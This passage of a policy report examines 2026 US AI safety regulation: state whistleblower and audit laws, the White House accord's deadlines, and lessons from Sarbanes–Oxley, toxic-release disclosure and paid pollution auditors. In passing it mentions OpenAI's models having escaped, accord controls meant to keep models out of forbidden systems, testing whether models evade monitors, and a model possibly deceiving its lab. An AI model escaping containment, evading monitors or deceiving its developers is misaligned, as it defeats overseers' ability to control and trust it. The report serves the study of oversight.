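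The federal government could still weaken these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI rules, and a task force began work in January. The task force had filed no lawsuits by March, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). Illinois enacted its law in July despite the administration's opposition.

### Who may report a danger, and to whom

SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue a lab that violates their rights and recover their legal costs, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Illinois forbids contracts and policies that stop certain employees from reporting breaches of its act. From January, a lab there could not use an exit agreement like the one OpenAI had in 2024 to stop those employees from reporting breaches to the state. Employees in New York will have to rely on more general employment law.

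The protection's limits would have mattered in the disputes of 2026. A pre-final version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. They may report to the state, a federal authority, a manager or another covered colleague with power to investigate. Jacob Coxon did capability research and published his warning on X, and either fact would have excluded him. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October might have counted as covered staff, but the permitted recipients do not include outside researchers or nonprofits such as METR.

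Such protection still makes a safety post somewhat more attractive, because the person in it risks less by doing the job honestly. The Illinois text also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who complained every month and share complaints with directors every quarter. Written records that reach the board would make it harder for leaders to agree and then do nothing, as Kokotajlo said OpenAI's leaders did, but nobody would have to act on the complaint.

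### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. The deadlines below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

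| Deadline | Commitment | What the company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How many people it has, and whether they are new |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Which auditor, and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How ambitious the plan is |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
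| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | What follows if the committee finds a problem |

The controls are supposed to monitor models' alignment and keep them out of computer systems they should not enter, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord therefore mainly favours engineers who contain and monitor models, whom OpenAI already needed after its models escaped. Unlike the proposals for minimum shares of compute, the accord reserves none for safety research, so a lab could meet every deadline while its alignment researchers waited for chips.

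The companies have no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though they have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, one company's audit could involve months of experiments on its strongest model, while another's could be a review of its paperwork.

Companies may feel more pressure to comply than the word "voluntary" suggests. One of the task force's vice-chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo justifying Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. That designation showed companies what the government can do to a supplier it distrusts. But officials could use the same discretion to overlook a weak audit by a company they like, which would be harder for a court enforcing a statute.

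### Where the auditors will come from

The White House set no size for the internal teams and no scope for the audits, so any estimate of the staff they need would be a guess. But demand is clearly growing. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and California has ordered separate child-safety audits of chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

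Governments are recruiting too. New York's new AI oversight office announced its first full-time hire in September, little more than three months before its law takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state has also opened a centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to test advanced systems and help review labs' frameworks. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November.

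Some audit work suits accountants and security specialists, who know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures. Testing whether a model can evade its monitors takes machine learning skills that people mostly acquire at labs. Illinois wants auditors to have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier safety. Many of these experts will probably be former lab employees, as Miles Brundage was when he founded AVERI.

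In the invented example of 100 researchers, 70 start out in capability work, 10 in safety and 20 in influence. Suppose a law makes the labs pay for 15 outside auditors, whatever they cost, and only these researchers can do the job. Pay rises from $3 million to $3.5 million, and the labs keep 65 people on capability, 5 on safety and 15 on influence. The number of people checking or improving safety doubles to 20, but the labs lose half of their safety researchers. To bring the safety teams back to ten, the audits would have to make each safety researcher worth $0.75 million more, perhaps because somebody has to fix what the auditors find.

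Whether this is a loss depends on what the five were doing. An auditor can see problems at several labs and doesn't report to a manager who wants to launch a model. But auditors mostly test existing models, so research on controlling much smarter systems could shrink further.

Under California's AB 1405, moving from a lab to an audit firm is slower than moving the other way. An audit firm may not assign someone to an audit if they held material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An OpenAI safety manager could audit Anthropic at once but would have to wait a year to audit their own former work. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work at a frontier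 lab next year has some reason to avoid antagonizing it.

### What comparable rules achieved

The accord resembles the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, in combining internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Section 404 of the act makes many listed companies pay an auditor to check the controls behind their accounts. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the act.

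In a 2010 paper, Peter Iliev compared small companies just above and just below the size at which section 404 began to apply. He found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees, led companies to report their profits more cautiously, and lowered the market value of small firms. Because companies on either side of the cut-off were otherwise alike, this is strong evidence that the rule itself raised demand for auditors and changed what companies reported. The study doesn't show how a rule would affect much richer companies such as frontier labs.

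More demand didn't bring in more audit firms. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox counted over 600 small auditors that stopped serving listed companies between 2001 and 2008, as the act introduced inspections and stricter rules. The firms that left tended to do worse work than those that stayed. California's register could similarly remove weak AI auditors and leave labs competing for the rest, which would raise pay for people qualified to audit.

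The best-known disclosure rule is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Factories had to publish the amount of each listed chemical they released. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals that were listed for the whole period fell by about 46 per cent.

James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell most then cut emissions more than others in their industries. These findings fit the idea that publication works through outsiders' reactions, although the government also tightened its limits on air pollution in 1990.

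Some of the reported improvement may not have been real. Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings hadn't always fallen as much as the reported emissions. Lori Bennear estimated that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories dropping below the size at which they had to report, so their remaining emissions disappeared from the data. State AI laws have a similar weakness. As training gets more efficient, a lab may be able to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and it would not have to report on that model.

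The inventory also made factories easy to compare, which the AI laws don't do for labs. It gave every factory a figure in pounds, so a reporter could quickly rank them. A frontier framework is a long document written in the lab's own terms, and two labs can define the same danger differently. Figures for safety staff and compute would be easier to compare, but also easier to manipulate.

### Why a prospectus is riskier than a blog post

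Investors can punish a company for a false claim by suing it as well as by selling their shares, but how easily they can win depends on where the company made the claim. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can recover losses if the prospectus contained a false statement that mattered to investors, or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors, the executives who signed the offering documents and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they show they checked the claims with reasonable care.

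A buyer who sues over a blog post usually has to prove that the company knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, and that the statement caused the loss. While a company is private, few people trade its shares because of a post. Blog posts still carry risk, as the states' deception suits against OpenAI show, but an honest mistake in one is far less expensive.

Anthropic's listing raised $81.3 billion. If its shares fell 10 per cent below the offer price because a safety statement in the prospectus proved false, the buyers could seek up to $8.1 billion, about 8,000 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. Anthropic would try to show that the fall had other causes, but a company facing a claim that large will still want evidence for every safety statement in its prospectus, and it needs safety staff to supply that evidence.

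A company can also protect itself by saying less. Anthropic gave its 6 per cent figure in a blog post but did not report safety spending in its prospectus. There may be an innocent explanation, but liability would give any lab a reason to leave such figures out of a prospectus. Vague assurances also carry less legal risk, because courts often decide that no reasonable investor would rely on them. Listed companies must describe their workforce, including the staffing measures they use to run the business, if that information is important to investors. If regulators decided that safety staffing was important to a lab's investors, leaving it out would become riskier.

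A listing also changes what an employee can gain by speaking up. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. A safety researcher whose evidence led to a $100 million penalty for misleading investors could receive at least $10 million, which might be worth more than the unvested shares they would lose. The reward is only for exposing breaches of securities law, so an employee whose company accurately described a dangerous model wouldn't qualify.

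### Relabelling, paperwork and auditors' pay

A lab that must have a safety team can create one by relabeling existing staff. Suppose 30 engineers already test models before release, and the lab puts 20 of them in a new monitoring team. It has kept its promise under the accord without hiring anyone. Illinois forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about following the framework, but the lab could truthfully call the new group a monitoring team.

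The problem is worse when the same work serves both safety and capability. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing a rule for safety compute before it knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. Such spillovers change the rule's downsides, so the regulator may set it too high or too low. The better remedy is probably to examine what a team has the power to do. Illinois's auditors will have to assess whether a lab has given real power to the senior people responsible for its safety procedures. A team that can see training logs and delay a release is useful regardless of its members' previous work.

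Rules can also take researchers away from research to write reports. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies about their first year of complying with section 404. The companies reported an average cost of $4.36 million, of which $1.34 million was for their own staff and the rest was for outside consultants, software and auditors. This suggests that companies can outsource much of the compliance work, though a frontier lab can't easily outsource judging whether its model might deceive it.

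The state laws limit the burden in some ways. A lab can include its transparency report in the longer document it already publishes with a new model. California must also try to avoid duplicate checks by letting auditors reuse similar work. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use that New York and Illinois require are harder to dismiss as paperwork, because a lab has to assess the risks before it can summarise them. The state also needs to check that each lab's framework commits it to making these assessments, since a lab that made none would have nothing to summarise.

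When auditors check whether a lab has complied with its own framework, the lab has another reason to keep the framework vague, because almost any testing satisfies a promise of "appropriate testing". An expert quoted by CIO Dive made the general point that auditing works best against a defined standard. California's legislature removed independent audits from SB 53 before it passed, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, and its 2026 laws regulate auditors without requiring developers to use them. The laws do give developers a reason to get an audit, since in a lawsuit over harm from a model, having had one is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A lab could therefore want an audit for its legal defense, and would then prefer one that finds few problems.

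The most serious objection is that the lab pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan then ran a two-year experiment that randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, other people repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

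The random assignment makes this unusually good evidence that auditors' incentives matter, and that honest audits can change what the audited company does. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure again than the quality of a lab's safety procedures.

The Illinois text adopts only part of this remedy. It bars auditors and labs from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. But the lab still picks the auditor and can switch the next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Sarbanes–Oxley had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor and created a board, funded by listed companies, to inspect auditors' work. The accord's board committees will receive the AI auditors' reports, and labs could let them choose the auditors as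 well.

Illinois could go further without a new tax. It already plans to charge large developers a proportional share of the cost of running the act, and it could pay state-assigned auditors the same way. It could also have a second team repeat a sample of the auditors' tests. Random assignment would be difficult while so few firms can do the work, and labs would object to giving their secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen. The law already lets labs require auditors to read sensitive material on site and take no copies, which partly answers that objection. Newsom's executive order raised the bolder possibility of placing approved auditors inside the labs full time. They would see much more than a yearly visitor, but they would also work every day beside the people they were judging, at companies that could offer them a job.
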